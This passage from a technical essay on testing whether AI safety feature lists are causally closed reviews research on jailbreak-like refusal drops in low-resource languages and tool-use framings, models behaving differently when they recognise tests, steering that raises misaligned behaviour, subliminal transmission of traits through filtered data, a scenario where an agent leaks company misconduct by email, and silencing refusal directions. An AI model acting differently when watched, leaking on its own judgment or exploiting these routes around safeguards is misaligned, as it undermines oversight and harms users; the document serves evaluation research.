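Some methods replace the extra settings with assumptions about the shape of the relationships. *Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) fits the same flexible kernel regression of the outcome on the treatment and covariates twice, giving more weight to cases with large input values the second time. If there is no confounder and the regression has the right form, the errors are unrelated to the inputs, and both fits approach the same curve. A confounder makes the errors depend on the inputs, so the best-fitting curve usually changes with the weights. The test rejects the hypothesis of no confounder if any coefficient differs between the fits by more than chance would explain.

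This method assumes that the hidden variable adds one term to the treatment and another to the outcome, without changing the treatment's effect. Session length violates this assumption in the running example, because it raises the harm rate by 8 percentage points for risky requests and by only 0.4 points for the others. The method also requires a kernel that can represent the true curve and inputs that are not normally distributed. In a linear model with normal variables, a confounder changes both fits equally, so comparing them cannot reveal the confounder.

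The method also cannot detect the confounder in the two-column log. With only two values of S and no covariates, every weighting gives the same harm rates, 8.4% and 0.26%, so the fits agree.

In simulations based on the twin data, with 1,000 cases per run, the method raised no false alarms in 30 runs and detected more than 95% of confounders above a moderate strength. But the simulated outcomes were sums of squared variables and noise, which suits the method's assumptions. Finding no confounder in a real log would be weak evidence that none exists, unless the developer had reason to believe the logged harms arise in a similar way.

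Sometimes a confounder is missing from the structured data but appears in the text of a conversation. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, study this problem in intensive care, where nurses' notes record confusion or agitation that the structured data omit. Their method selects a small set of words and checks whether the errors in predicting treatment are independent of the errors in predicting the outcome. If they are dependent, the words are not enough to remove confounding, but the words may be insufficient even if the errors are independent.

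Adjusting for the whole text can leave few comparable patients who received different treatments. With enough words, a model can predict almost perfectly which patients were treated, even if the real confounder leaves plenty of overlap between the treated and untreated groups. Similarly, a developer who adjusts for the full transcript of each session may find no risky and safe requests left to compare. Internal features can be confounded too, for example when a prompt's topic affects both the activation and the harm.

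### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect is known to be zero, so any association must have another source. For the running example, the developer could use network disconnections, which the danger of a request cannot cause. Suppose they occur in 20% of long sessions and 5% of short ones. Because 80% of risky requests and 40% of other requests come from long sessions, the disconnection rates are

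S = 1: 0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 5% = 17%

S = 0: 0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 5% = 11%

Without confounding, both would be 12.5%. The gap suggests that something affects both request danger and disconnections, and session length is an obvious candidate.

The control must depend on the same hidden variable that confounds S and harm. If long sessions were no more likely to disconnect, the two disconnection rates would match and the developer would miss the confounder. The developer must also be sure that S has no effect on the control. If the safety feature were the agent's permissions, for example, an agent with more permissions might cause more disconnections by using the network more.

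The sample must also be large enough. With 2,000 requests, the six-point gap is about 3.2 times its standard error, but with 200 the test would detect it only about one time in six. *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (2026), which proposes standards for computer models of patients, includes negative controls among its falsification tests. It requires these tests to have enough power to detect the smallest violation that matters, which must be specified in advance. Under its standards, a test without that power is inconclusive, and a pass is evidence that someone tried to refute the model, but not positive evidence for a causal claim.

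### Pearl's instrumental inequality

A hidden confounder makes it harder to tell whether another variable affects harm directly. Suppose a coin toss assigns each session one of two interface versions, F = 0 or F = 1, and the version affects how often the agent has permission to delete files. If the version predicts harm among sessions with the same permission, it may affect harm directly. But if a hidden variable affects both permission and harm, explaining away could produce the same pattern.

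Pearl's instrumental inequality can sometimes settle the matter. A variable F is a valid instrument if it affects S, affects Y only through S, and is independent of the hidden causes that S and Y share. Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conditional Independence*, give the inequality for yes-or-no variables:

P(Y = y, S = s | F = 0) + P(Y = 1 − y, S = s | F = 1) ≤ 1

The inequality must hold for all four combinations of y and s. Suppose F affects harm only through S, and consider the case S = 1. Each session would then be either always harmful or always harmless when S = 1, under both interfaces. The sessions that are harmless with S = 1 under one interface must therefore be of a different kind from those that are harmful with S = 1 under the other, so the two shares add up to at most 1, whatever the hidden confounder's effect.

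Suppose the agent has delete permission in 90% of sessions under the old interface and 95% under the new one. Among those sessions, harm occurs 2% of the time under the old interface and 20% under the new one. The sum is then

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 1.07

The coin toss rules out a common cause of F and harm, so the interface must affect harm by some route other than permission. This refutes closure whether or not a confounder exists.

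The inequality is much less useful for rare harms. If the agent had delete permission in only half of the sessions under each interface, the sum for S = 1 could not exceed 1, even if all of those sessions under the new interface ended in harm. A violation requires S to take the same value in most sessions and the harm rates to differ substantially between interfaces. When the inequality holds, the interface may still affect harm directly.

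Rahman and colleagues use such constraints to find faults in computer systems, where F marks whether the system is working normally or failing. They train neural networks to search for causal models that fit both states, instead of checking individual inequalities. On records from a demonstration online shop, the method's top suggestion was correct 88% of the time, versus 75% for the best alternative. The search can use constraints that nobody has written down, but it relies on knowledge of the causal graph.

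### How wrong the log could be

When no test applies, the developer can still calculate limits on the error. In the running example, 25% of requests are risky and 8.4% of those lead to harm. The developer can't tell from the log what would have happened if the other 75% had been risky too. The harm rate after setting S = 1 would be 0.25 × 8.4% = 2.1% if none of them had led to harm, and 77.1% if all of them had. These limits need no assumptions about the confounder, but they are too wide to support a decision.

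Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by assuming a limit on the strength of confounding. Suppose the developer assumes that the other requests, if made risky, would have a harm rate between half and twice 8.4%. The harm rate after setting S = 1 is then between 5.3% and 14.7%, which includes the true 6.0%. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recommends this kind of approach for average effects and describes methods based on risk ratios as best suited to yes-or-no outcomes.

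*Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) introduced a widely used bound for risk ratios. Let a be the largest factor by which any value of the hidden variable is more common at S = 1 than at S = 0. Let b be the largest factor by which the hidden variable can change the harm rate at fixed S. Confounding can then inflate the risk ratio by at most

B = ab / (a + b − 1)

In the running example, long sessions make up 80% of risky requests and 40% of the others, so a = 2. They multiply the harm rate by five, so b = 5. Session length can therefore inflate the observed ratio of 32.3 by a factor of at most 10/6, or about 1.67, so the true ratio must be at least 32.3/1.67 = 19.4. It is actually 20. Without limits on a and b, the formula in *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives a range from about 0.08 to 395.

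A developer concerned with closure also needs to know the harm rate in the most dangerous sessions. If the hidden variable changes the rate at most fivefold, the rate for risky requests is at most 5 × 8.4% = 42% in any kind of session. The true maximum is 10%, but the developer can't infer that from the log.

### The E-value

The E-value measures how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away an observed risk ratio (RR) completely. It is the smallest common value of a and b that makes B as large as the observed ratio. Setting a = b = g gives g²/(2g − 1) = RR, and the solution is

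E-value = RR + sqrt(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2.5, the E-value is 2.5 + sqrt(2.5 × 1.5), or about 4.4. A confounder could explain the whole association if it were 4.4 times as common in one group as in the other and multiplied the risk by 4.4. One factor can be smaller if the other is larger, so a confounder that multiplied the risk by ten would need to be only three times as common.

The main criticism is that the E-value is just a transformation of the risk ratio, so two studies that find a ratio of 2.5 get the same E-value even if only one has a plausible strong confounder. Several weaker confounders may also have a large combined effect. In *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) examined how 87 published papers used the measure. They found that few papers concluded that confounding threatened their results, and that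 the E-values in those few were similar in size to the E-values in the rest.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, reply that almost any quantitative tool can be misused and that the remedy is better reporting. They add that 52 of the 69 comparison papers, none of which used E-values, did not discuss unmeasured confounding. This is a good reason to do some sensitivity analysis, but it doesn't answer the objection that an E-value contains no information about actual confounders.

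In the running example, the E-value is about 64, but a much weaker confounder raised the ratio from 20 to 32. The E-value measures only how strong a confounder would have to be if risky requests had no effect on harm, which few developers would suspect. A safety report should instead name the likely confounders, state a plausible range for a and b, and give the resulting limits on the harm rate.

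*Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026) describes a Bayesian version that assigns probabilities to different strengths of confounding. This gives a distribution of possible effects instead of one threshold. The data cannot determine how strong the confounder is, so the distribution depends heavily on the probabilities chosen at the start.

*The impossible confounder* applies a similar method to COVID-19 vaccines, where the observed risk ratio was 0.08. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains that analysts take the reciprocal of ratios below 1 before calculating the E-value, which is about 24 here. Even under assumptions that allowed very strong confounders, the analysis put the probability that one could explain the result at 3.9%. That figure follows from the chosen assumptions and is not a measured frequency, but readers can see and dispute those assumptions.

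### Proxies of an unmeasured cause

Developers often respond to a suspected hidden cause by recording more variables. Suppose the log still lacks session length but has a new column for high memory use, which occurs in 80% of long sessions and 20% of short ones. Memory use has no effect on harm, but among risky requests the harm rate is 9.5% when memory use is high and 6.0% when it is low, because high memory use is a sign of a long session.

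With 2,000 risky requests, this difference is about 2.9 times its standard error, and with 20,000 it is about nine times. The developer may conclude with growing confidence that high memory use causes harm. Ramos (2026) proves a general version of this result in *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding*. If analysts keep adding proxies of an unmeasured cause and interpret each significant association as causal, the probability of a false causal finding approaches 1 as the sample grows.

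The proof is short because any reasonable test will eventually detect a real association. The result matters in practice because the usual precautions don't help. Correcting for the number of tests reduces chance findings, but these associations are real, and repeating the study will probably confirm them. Token counts, tool calls and server costs could each also be mistaken for a cause of harm in the same log.

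Adjusting for a proxy removes only part of the confounding. If the developer compares requests with the same memory use and averages over the whole population, the estimated harm rate for S = 1 is

0.50 × 9.5% + 0.50 × 6.0% ≈ 7.8%

The unadjusted rate was 8.4% and the correct rate is 6.0%, so adjusting for a proxy that is right 80% of the time removes only about a quarter of the error. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) argues that, in general, adjustment requires the confounders to be measured without error.

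A list that includes many proxies for session length may identify long sessions almost perfectly and predict harm well. But like the earlier list that included task type, it would not be causally closed, because session length would still affect harm directly.

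## Experiments that fix the safety features and vary everything else

In the last example, high memory use predicted harm only because it was a sign of a long session. A tester can discover this by taking a set of risky requests, raising memory use for a random half of them, and comparing the harm rates. Because the half is chosen at random, higher memory use no longer indicates a longer session, and the two halves have the same harm rate. If the tester assigns session length at random instead, long and short sessions still have different harm rates, because session length does affect harm.

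The most direct test of closure is to keep S constant, assign W at random, and check whether the harm rate changes. Random assignment also prevents the explaining away that earlier made language a clue to the user's intent. For example, if the tester translates a random half of a fixed set of requests, the translated requests come from the same authors, with the same intentions, as the rest.

To keep S constant while lengthening a session, the tester should add only harmless messages and have the complete input scored by raters who don't know the experiment's purpose. Variables the tester doesn't assign keep their values from the test environment, so if long sessions are dangerous only when the agent has a tool that the test environment lacks, randomly assigning session length will show no effect.

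### Varying many factors at once

Suppose the tester lists 30 yes-or-no factors in W, such as whether the session is long, whether the user writes in English and whether the agent can search the web. A full factorial design, which tests every combination, would need 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) configurations.

Changing one factor at a time needs only 31 configurations, but it uses the data inefficiently. With 2,000 risky requests, each configuration gets about 65. If long sessions raise the harm rate from 2% to 10%, the difference is only about twice its standard error. The tester can instead set every factor by a coin toss for each request. About 1,000 requests then have long sessions and 1,000 have short ones, and the same requests also divide into halves for each of the other 29 factors. If the other factors have no effect, the difference is about 7.6 times its standard error.

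Varying the factors in a scenario is a more reliable way to learn which ones matter than asking the model. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports on a scenario in which an agent can disclose a company's misconduct by email. The agent did so in 29% of runs when the recipient was a reporter and 23% when it was a regulator, and more often when the recipient had money at stake. The model gave many motives at once for its actions. Removing the ethical content from the scenario had the largest effect, although ethics was not the motive the model cited most often.

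Some harms occur only when several factors coincide. A covering array is a list of configurations that includes every combination of values for any small group of factors. For pairs of factors, eight configurations are enough to cover all 30:

- In the first configuration, every factor is off.
- In the other seven, each factor is on exactly four times, and no two factors are on in the same four configurations.

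There are 35 ways to choose four configurations out of seven, so this method works for up to 35 factors. Any two factors are both off in the first configuration. They are both on in at least one other, because two groups of four chosen from seven must overlap. Since the groups differ, each factor is also on at least once when the other is off.

Three factors that are each on in four of the eight configurations may never all be on together. For example, one could be on in configurations 2, 3, 4 and 5, another in 2, 3, 6 and 7, and a third in 4, 5, 6 and 8. An agent that causes harm only in long sessions, in a language other than English and with access to a payment tool could therefore pass all eight tests. To cover triples, the tester could choose configurations at random. There are 32,480 ways to pick three of the 30 factors and set each one on or off, and 100 random configurations have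 about a 5% chance of missing at least one of them.

Covering arrays come from software testing, where a faulty combination often fails every time. An AI system may cause harm in only some of the runs with a dangerous combination. If harm occurs in 10% of those runs, the tester needs 29 runs with that combination for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful event, and many more to distinguish that rate from a background rate of 2%.

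### Random variation and searches for the worst case

Testing random configurations measures the average effect of W, including average leakage, but the average can be low even when some combination of factors is dangerous. Suppose the harm rate is 0.05% when all 30 factors are off, and each of ten factors doubles it. With all ten on, the rate is 51%. If the tester sets every factor by coin toss, the average rate is only 2.9%, and fewer than one configuration in a thousand has all ten on.

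The tester can use the random results to help find the worst case. With 10,000 requests, the effect of each of the ten factors is about 5.7 times its standard error. The tester can then turn on every factor that appears to raise the harm rate and measure the combination directly.

This approach works because each factor has some effect when the others vary. If harm occurred only when 20 factors were on together, about one random configuration in a million would be harmful, and testing smaller combinations would give no clue to which one. A search that finds no harm therefore doesn't establish an upper bound on harm, and an agent optimizing for some other goal may still reach the combination the tester missed.

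A search can also overstate the harm rate of the worst configurations it finds. Suppose the tester tries 1,000 configurations with 50 requests each, and the true harm rate is 2% in all of them. About three configurations will show a rate of 10% or more by chance. The tester should rerun the worst configurations on new requests and report only the second set of results.

### The same request in another language or channel

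Several studies have kept a harmful request the same while changing how it reaches the model. They usually measure refusals, which are only a rough guide to harm, since a model that doesn't refuse may still fail at the task.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, translated 385 harmful requests into 18 languages and grouped the languages by how much training text is available. One model complied with about 8% of the requests in the languages with the most training text, and with more than 70% in the two groups with the least. Two other models also complied more often in languages with little training text, by differing amounts.

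If S is the danger of the request and the translations are accurate, these results refute closure for refusal. However, Ifebi and colleagues used machine translation, which may have made some requests less clear or less dangerous. They also translated the answers back into English for an automatic judge to score, and counted an answer as compliance whenever the judge didn't label it a refusal. These problems are probably worse in languages with less training text, so measurement error may explain part of the gap. All three models were small.

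Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, compared conversation with tool use in eight models. They left the text of each harmful request unchanged and altered the instructions and tools around it step by step. The refusal rates at three of the steps were:

| Model | Conversation, no tools | Tools available, reply in words | Instruction to use tools |
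|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |

As an intermediate step, telling the model to act as an agent without giving it tools changed refusal rates by at most about eight points, and not always in the same direction. Most of the decline therefore came from making the tools available and telling the model to use them. Rodríguez and colleagues averaged over three wordings of each instruction, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of words.

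This refutes a developer's list that contains only the danger of the request. If the list also includes the agent's permissions, making tools available changes S, so the difference between the first two columns doesn't count against closure. But the model has access to the relevant tools in both of the last two columns, and refusal still falls by 3 to 44 points between them. A developer could defend the list only by treating the instruction to use tools as part of the request and giving it a higher danger rating.

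Some of the gap between the first two columns could also come from a change in scoring method. Rodríguez and colleagues used an automatic judge to score conversations, but looked for specific tool calls when tools were available. The change doesn't affect the gap between the last two columns.

Changing the channel may also change whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) checked for this in a study of how faithfully 15 models' written reasoning reflected a preference cue from either the user or a tool. The reasoning mentioned a test in 2.7% of user cases and 0.9% of tool cases. Excluding those cases did not remove the difference between channels, and in some models the difference grew. This check can only exclude cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test.

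### Recognition of tests as a hidden variable

A model recognizes a test when its internal processing distinguishes the test from ordinary use. Recognition is part of W, and it is especially troublesome because it is probably common in every test suite and rare in use. Suppose risky requests lead to harm 1% of the time when the model recognizes a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If the model recognizes 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real sessions for tests, the harm rate is 1.8% in testing and 4.6% in use. Comparing test suites won't reveal this difference if the model recognizes all of them equally often.

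Testers often measure recognition by searching a model's written reasoning for statements that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes UK AI Security Institute results that show the weakness of this method. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who relied on the written reasoning alone would have concluded that recognition had become rarer.

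Removing the statements doesn't necessarily remove the behaviour either. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to use a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in ordinary use. They resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The habit was still more common in tests, by 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another.

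Researchers have therefore tried to change recognition itself, mostly by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes steering several open models towards and away from test awareness. In realistic scenarios, the models carried out these shares of harmful tasks:

| Model | No steering | Towards awareness | Away from awareness |
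|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

In Qwen3, suppressing awareness doubled the share of harmful tasks carried out, so an ordinary test could make this model look safer than it is in use. In the other two models, suppressing awareness lowered the share, so an ordinary test could make them look more dangerous than they are. The developer can't correct for this awareness by adding a fixed safety margin, because the direction of the error differs between models.

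One possible reason is that there is more than one kind of recognition. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates reasoning that treats the situation as a test of ability from reasoning that treats it as a test of safety. In the one model studied, compliance with harmful requests was 24 to 46 points higher when the reasoning treated the situation as a test of ability. Intervening on the reasoning supported a causal link. Steering that lowers total recognition may therefore change the balance between the two kinds, so compliance could rise or fall.

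The evidence from larger commercial models is less detailed. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers steered the model against internal features related to tests. The model then mentioned tests less often, and its rate of misaligned responses sometimes rose. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a feature associated with fake or suspicious content. Steering that feature greatly reduced mentions of a test and increased misaligned behaviour.

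Anthropic later tried to inhibit test recognition in Claude Mythos Preview. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, the model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. If reduced test recognition caused the change, a feature list could be nearly closed for some harms and far from closed for others in the same model.

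The main doubt about these experiments is that the steering may have other effects. A feature for suspicious content may help a model recognize both a test and a malicious user. If researchers suppress it, the model may cooperate more with misuse only because it has become worse at recognizing bad intentions. To check this, they could apply the same steering when the model doesn't suspect a test. They should also compare it with steering of equal strength in random directions, because any large disturbance might weaken a model's safeguards.

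Researchers also may not know whether the steering changed test recognition at all. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, but not to mention this in its written reasoning. They tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations, using ten linear probes and two other families of methods. None predicted it reliably, even though the model used obvious cues such as the format of exam questions.

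Telling the same model that it was being tested had uneven effects. When the system prompt described the interaction as an evaluation, the symbol rate rose from 5.0% to 94.3% on one set of harmful requests, but only from 0% to 6.3% on a set of harmful agent tasks. If a tester used this prompt and found no change in behaviour on the second set, it would probably be because recognition had barely changed.

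A tester can also leave the model unchanged and make the test harder to recognize. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task affected the model's awareness of being tested, but the realism of the scenario did not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compared audits with real coding sessions, using internal probes and the model's own ratings of how artificial each transcript seemed. Both measures could identify fully invented conversations. Only the ratings could distinguish scenarios built from real sessions from the sessions themselves, but they could not identify invented scenarios in a real coding environment. Anthropic therefore had no single measure of which tests were realistic enough, though it judged that building scenarios from real sessions helped.

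The model mentioned a test in about 6% of the audit transcripts, more than earlier models did, and Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects" so far. This is weaker evidence than a steering experiment would provide, but a tester can extend the approach by running the same request in an invented scenario and in a reconstructed real session. If the harm rates differ when S is the same, the list of safety features is not causally closed, although the cause may be some other difference between the scenarios.

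### Training data and subliminal learning

Developers also use summaries to judge training data. If the examples contain nothing harmful, developers may conclude that a model trained on them won't acquire harmful traits. Here S is the visible content of the examples, Y is whether the trained model acquires an unwanted trait, and W includes which model wrote the examples.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported experiments that contradict this conclusion. The researchers start with two copies of the same language model. They give one copy, the teacher, a trait through an instruction such as "You love owls" or through extra training. The teacher then generates data on an unrelated subject, such as lists of numbers, computer code or solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers filter out any reference to the trait and train the other copy, the student, on what remains. They then ask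 the student many questions, such as "What is your favourite animal?"

*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that student models trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Cloud and colleagues, who called this effect subliminal learning, found that misalignment also passed from teacher to student through numbers, even after they removed numbers with negative associations.

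For a replication in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) filtered the data to keep only lists of positive integers below 1,000 with consistent separators, so no word could pass from teacher to student. They also report that Cloud and colleagues had tried and failed to identify the trait from the data using other language models.

### Why the starting model matters

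The effect is reliable only when teacher and student begin as the same model. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why. According to *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), the theorem shows that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the subject of the data.

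A simple case shows the reasoning. Let δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J be the matrix that gives the change in the outputs for a small change in the weights. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, the student's step is proportional to JᵀJδ. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, take its inner product with δ:

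δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so to this approximation the step never points away from the teacher. The result is zero only if δ has no effect on the outputs for that prompt. The argument doesn't depend on the prompt's subject, so training on a list of numbers can move the student towards a teacher whose outputs favour owls. If the two models started with different weights, Jδ would no longer approximate the difference in their outputs, and the argument would fail.

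The theorem doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. Real students take many steps and learn from sampled text, and a step in the teacher's general direction may transfer little of the trait. The theorem does explain why the choice of subject provides no protection. Egan and colleagues also found transmission on seven new kinds of task.

### Paraphrases with a fixed meaning

Lists of numbers have little visible content to hold constant. Gisler and colleagues ran a closer test of closure by fixing the meaning of ordinary sentences and varying the teacher. Teachers with and without a favourite animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that an automatic judge scored at 0.95 or less for faithfulness, or that contained words related to the trait.

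They then trained one student per teacher, each on 10,000 of that teacher's paraphrases. The student of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the student of the neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The 3.6-point difference for owls was not statistically significant.

A second experiment used original sentences that were hostile to the teacher's favourite animal. The effects were about the same as before, at 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Neutral paraphrases of the hostile sentences did not significantly change the student's preference, so frequent mentions of the animal don't explain the result.

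The main weakness is that only language models checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. A second judge rejected about 1% to 2% of the accepted paraphrases, and manual inspection found seven softened or reversed statements about dolphins and two about eagles. These seem too few to explain shifts of this size, but subtler differences in tone could remain. The study also tested only one model and only animal preferences, so it doesn't show that dangerous traits pass through paraphrases equally well.

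### What carries the trait

Some of the signal lies in a small number of tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes. Teachers with different favourite animals produce nearly identical lists when each always picks its most likely next token. Researchers call the few tokens where the lists differ "divergence tokens". Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* that excluding these tokens from training largely suppresses the effect.

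Hadley and Gultepe tested whether these differences have a hidden meaning. An owl-loving model might produce certain numbers because its training text associated them with owls, or because of accidental connections among its weights. They added random noise to the weights and used the same altered model as teacher and student. Noise should obscure meaningful associations but create more accidental connections. Transmission became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. This shows that accidental connections can carry a trait, though transmission in the original models may also depend on meaningful associations.

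*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which studied 30 colour preferences in one model, found strong transfer between similar traits. If the numbers carry a trait through accidental connections, data from teachers with similar traits need not have similar effects. The effects could still be similar if the student represents similar colours in similar ways.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a training method that uses less compute because it adjusts only a small set of added weights. If this is right, other training methods may be safer, but developers who use LoRA would still be wrong to judge the data by its visible content alone.

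The trait can also appear outside the student's text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) passed a teacher's preferences to a student through numbers, then used the student to interpret prompts for an image generator. The generator drew the teacher's favourite animal more often, but preferences for colours and styles did not appear in the images. A developer who tested only the student's written answers could miss some effects.

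### Whether data attribution can find the carriers

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributes to a behaviour. It compares the change in weights that an example produces with the change that would strengthen the behaviour, so it doesn't depend on what the example appears to mean. Weckbecker and colleagues tested three such methods on three models, with three animals for each.

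The best method was EK-FAC, which also accounts approximately for how sensitive the model is to changes in different weights. In one model, training on the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC ranked highest produced the same preference for dogs as training on all of them. Among whole examples, the top 30% were enough. The rankings were much less useful for elephants in the same model. In another model, rankings of whole examples were close to useless for every animal except dogs.

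One likely reason is that the few important tokens are scattered over many examples, so averaging the scores within each example hides them. Divergence tokens were usually a better guide than token-level attribution, but finding them requires several teachers with different traits. Attribution requires the developer to know which behaviour to look for, and neither method helps much with a trait that nobody suspects.

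Egan and colleagues address this problem by training the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. They assume the trait changes the weights in nearly the same way each time, while the abilities taught vary by dataset. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 units in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 6 and 1 units in the direction of some ability. The ability has the larger average, 3 units to 1. But dividing each average by the variance of its three values gives 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for the ability, so the trait ranks higher by this measure.

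The developer can identify the trait by amplifying the change in that direction and reading what the model writes. In the experiments, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other subjects. Removing the direction suppressed the trait and had little effect on the model's abilities. However, the method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, and it can miss a trait that is stronger in some datasets than in others. Amjith and colleagues describe a way to identify a trait from the weights of a single student, which worked for nearly all of their students. Both methods examine a model after training, so neither can rule out a trait in a dataset before training.

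### Which claim about training data survives

In these experiments, Gisler and colleagues changed only the teacher and kept the meaning of the examples nearly constant, as filters and automatic judges measure it. The student's preferences still changed, so meaning measured this way does not determine which traits a student acquires.

A student's final weights depend only on its starting weights, the exact tokens in the data and the training procedure, including any random choices. The teacher's trait affects the student only through the tokens, so the trait makes no further difference once all of these are fixed. This more detailed list is therefore causally closed, but it is almost useless as a summary because it includes everything about the data. To learn what a particular set of tokens will do, the developer may have to train a model on it.

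A more useful list would include the visible content, the teacher's starting model and the teacher's known traits. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data come from and testing the teacher directly. The records would have to cover more than the source of the text, since *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits also pass through a judge model's scores.

It is not yet known whether this list is closed. Gisler and colleagues describe the evidence for transmission between different models as mixed. One study found it, but traces of the trait remained in the text after filtering. A tester could pair teachers with students from the same starting model and from different ones, give half of the teachers a trait, and have all the teachers paraphrase the same sentences. If a trait passed between different starting models without any change in the sentences' meaning,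 a developer could no longer treat data from an unrelated model as safe.

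## Experiments on features inside language models

If the visible content of training data doesn't settle which traits a model acquires, a developer may prefer to look for the traits inside the model. Developers already put internal features, such as the activity along a direction that seems to represent deception, on their lists of safety features. Researchers often say that such a feature "controls" a behaviour, but this can mean several things:

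| Question | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Does the feature predict the behaviour? | Read the feature and compare it with what the model does |
| Does adding the feature produce the behaviour? | Raise the feature in a model that behaves well |
| Does removing the feature stop the behaviour? | Set the feature to zero in a model that behaves badly |
| Does anything else matter once the feature is fixed? | Hold the feature constant and change the rest of the model or its input |

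Only the last question is about causal closure, and a feature can get perfect results on the other three without being closed. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer only when feature A or feature B is active, and always does so then. A is active in 10% of answers and B in none. A then predicts harm without error, switching A on always produces harm, and removing A always prevents it. But if someone holds A at zero and switches B on, every answer is harmful. The developer may not know B exists, because it has never been active, and later training could activate it.

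### Detecting, steering and silencing

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Let the vector h stand for this list and let d be a direction of length 1. The value of the feature is the inner product h · d. A linear probe detects a behaviour by checking whether this value is above a threshold. Steering, described earlier, adds a multiple α of the direction:

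h → h + αd

Projection removes whatever the activations contain along the direction, so that the feature's value becomes zero:

h → h − (h · d)d

In 2026, an independent researcher compared detection, steering and projection, calling the last of these "silencing". The experiments covered refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researcher found each direction in two ways. The difference-of-means method subtracts the average activations in examples without the behaviour from the average in examples with it. The other method fits a logistic regression that predicts the behaviour. According to the researcher, every direction could steer the model, with larger doses having larger effects. Projecting the directions out gave mixed results:

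| Model and behaviour | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Silenced | Silenced |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Refusals rose by 3 points | Silenced |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Silenced | No effect |
| Mistral, refusal | Not silenced | Not silenced at three of four checkpoints |

The reported detection accuracies are inconsistent. They are measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random example with the behaviour above a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The summary gives an AUROC of 0.91 or higher for every direction, but the results table lists 0.49 for the difference-of-means direction in Mistral. If the table is right, that direction detects refusal no better than guessing, so its failure to silence refusal is unsurprising. The Gemma-2 result is better evidence that a direction can detect and steer a behaviour without being able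 to silence it.

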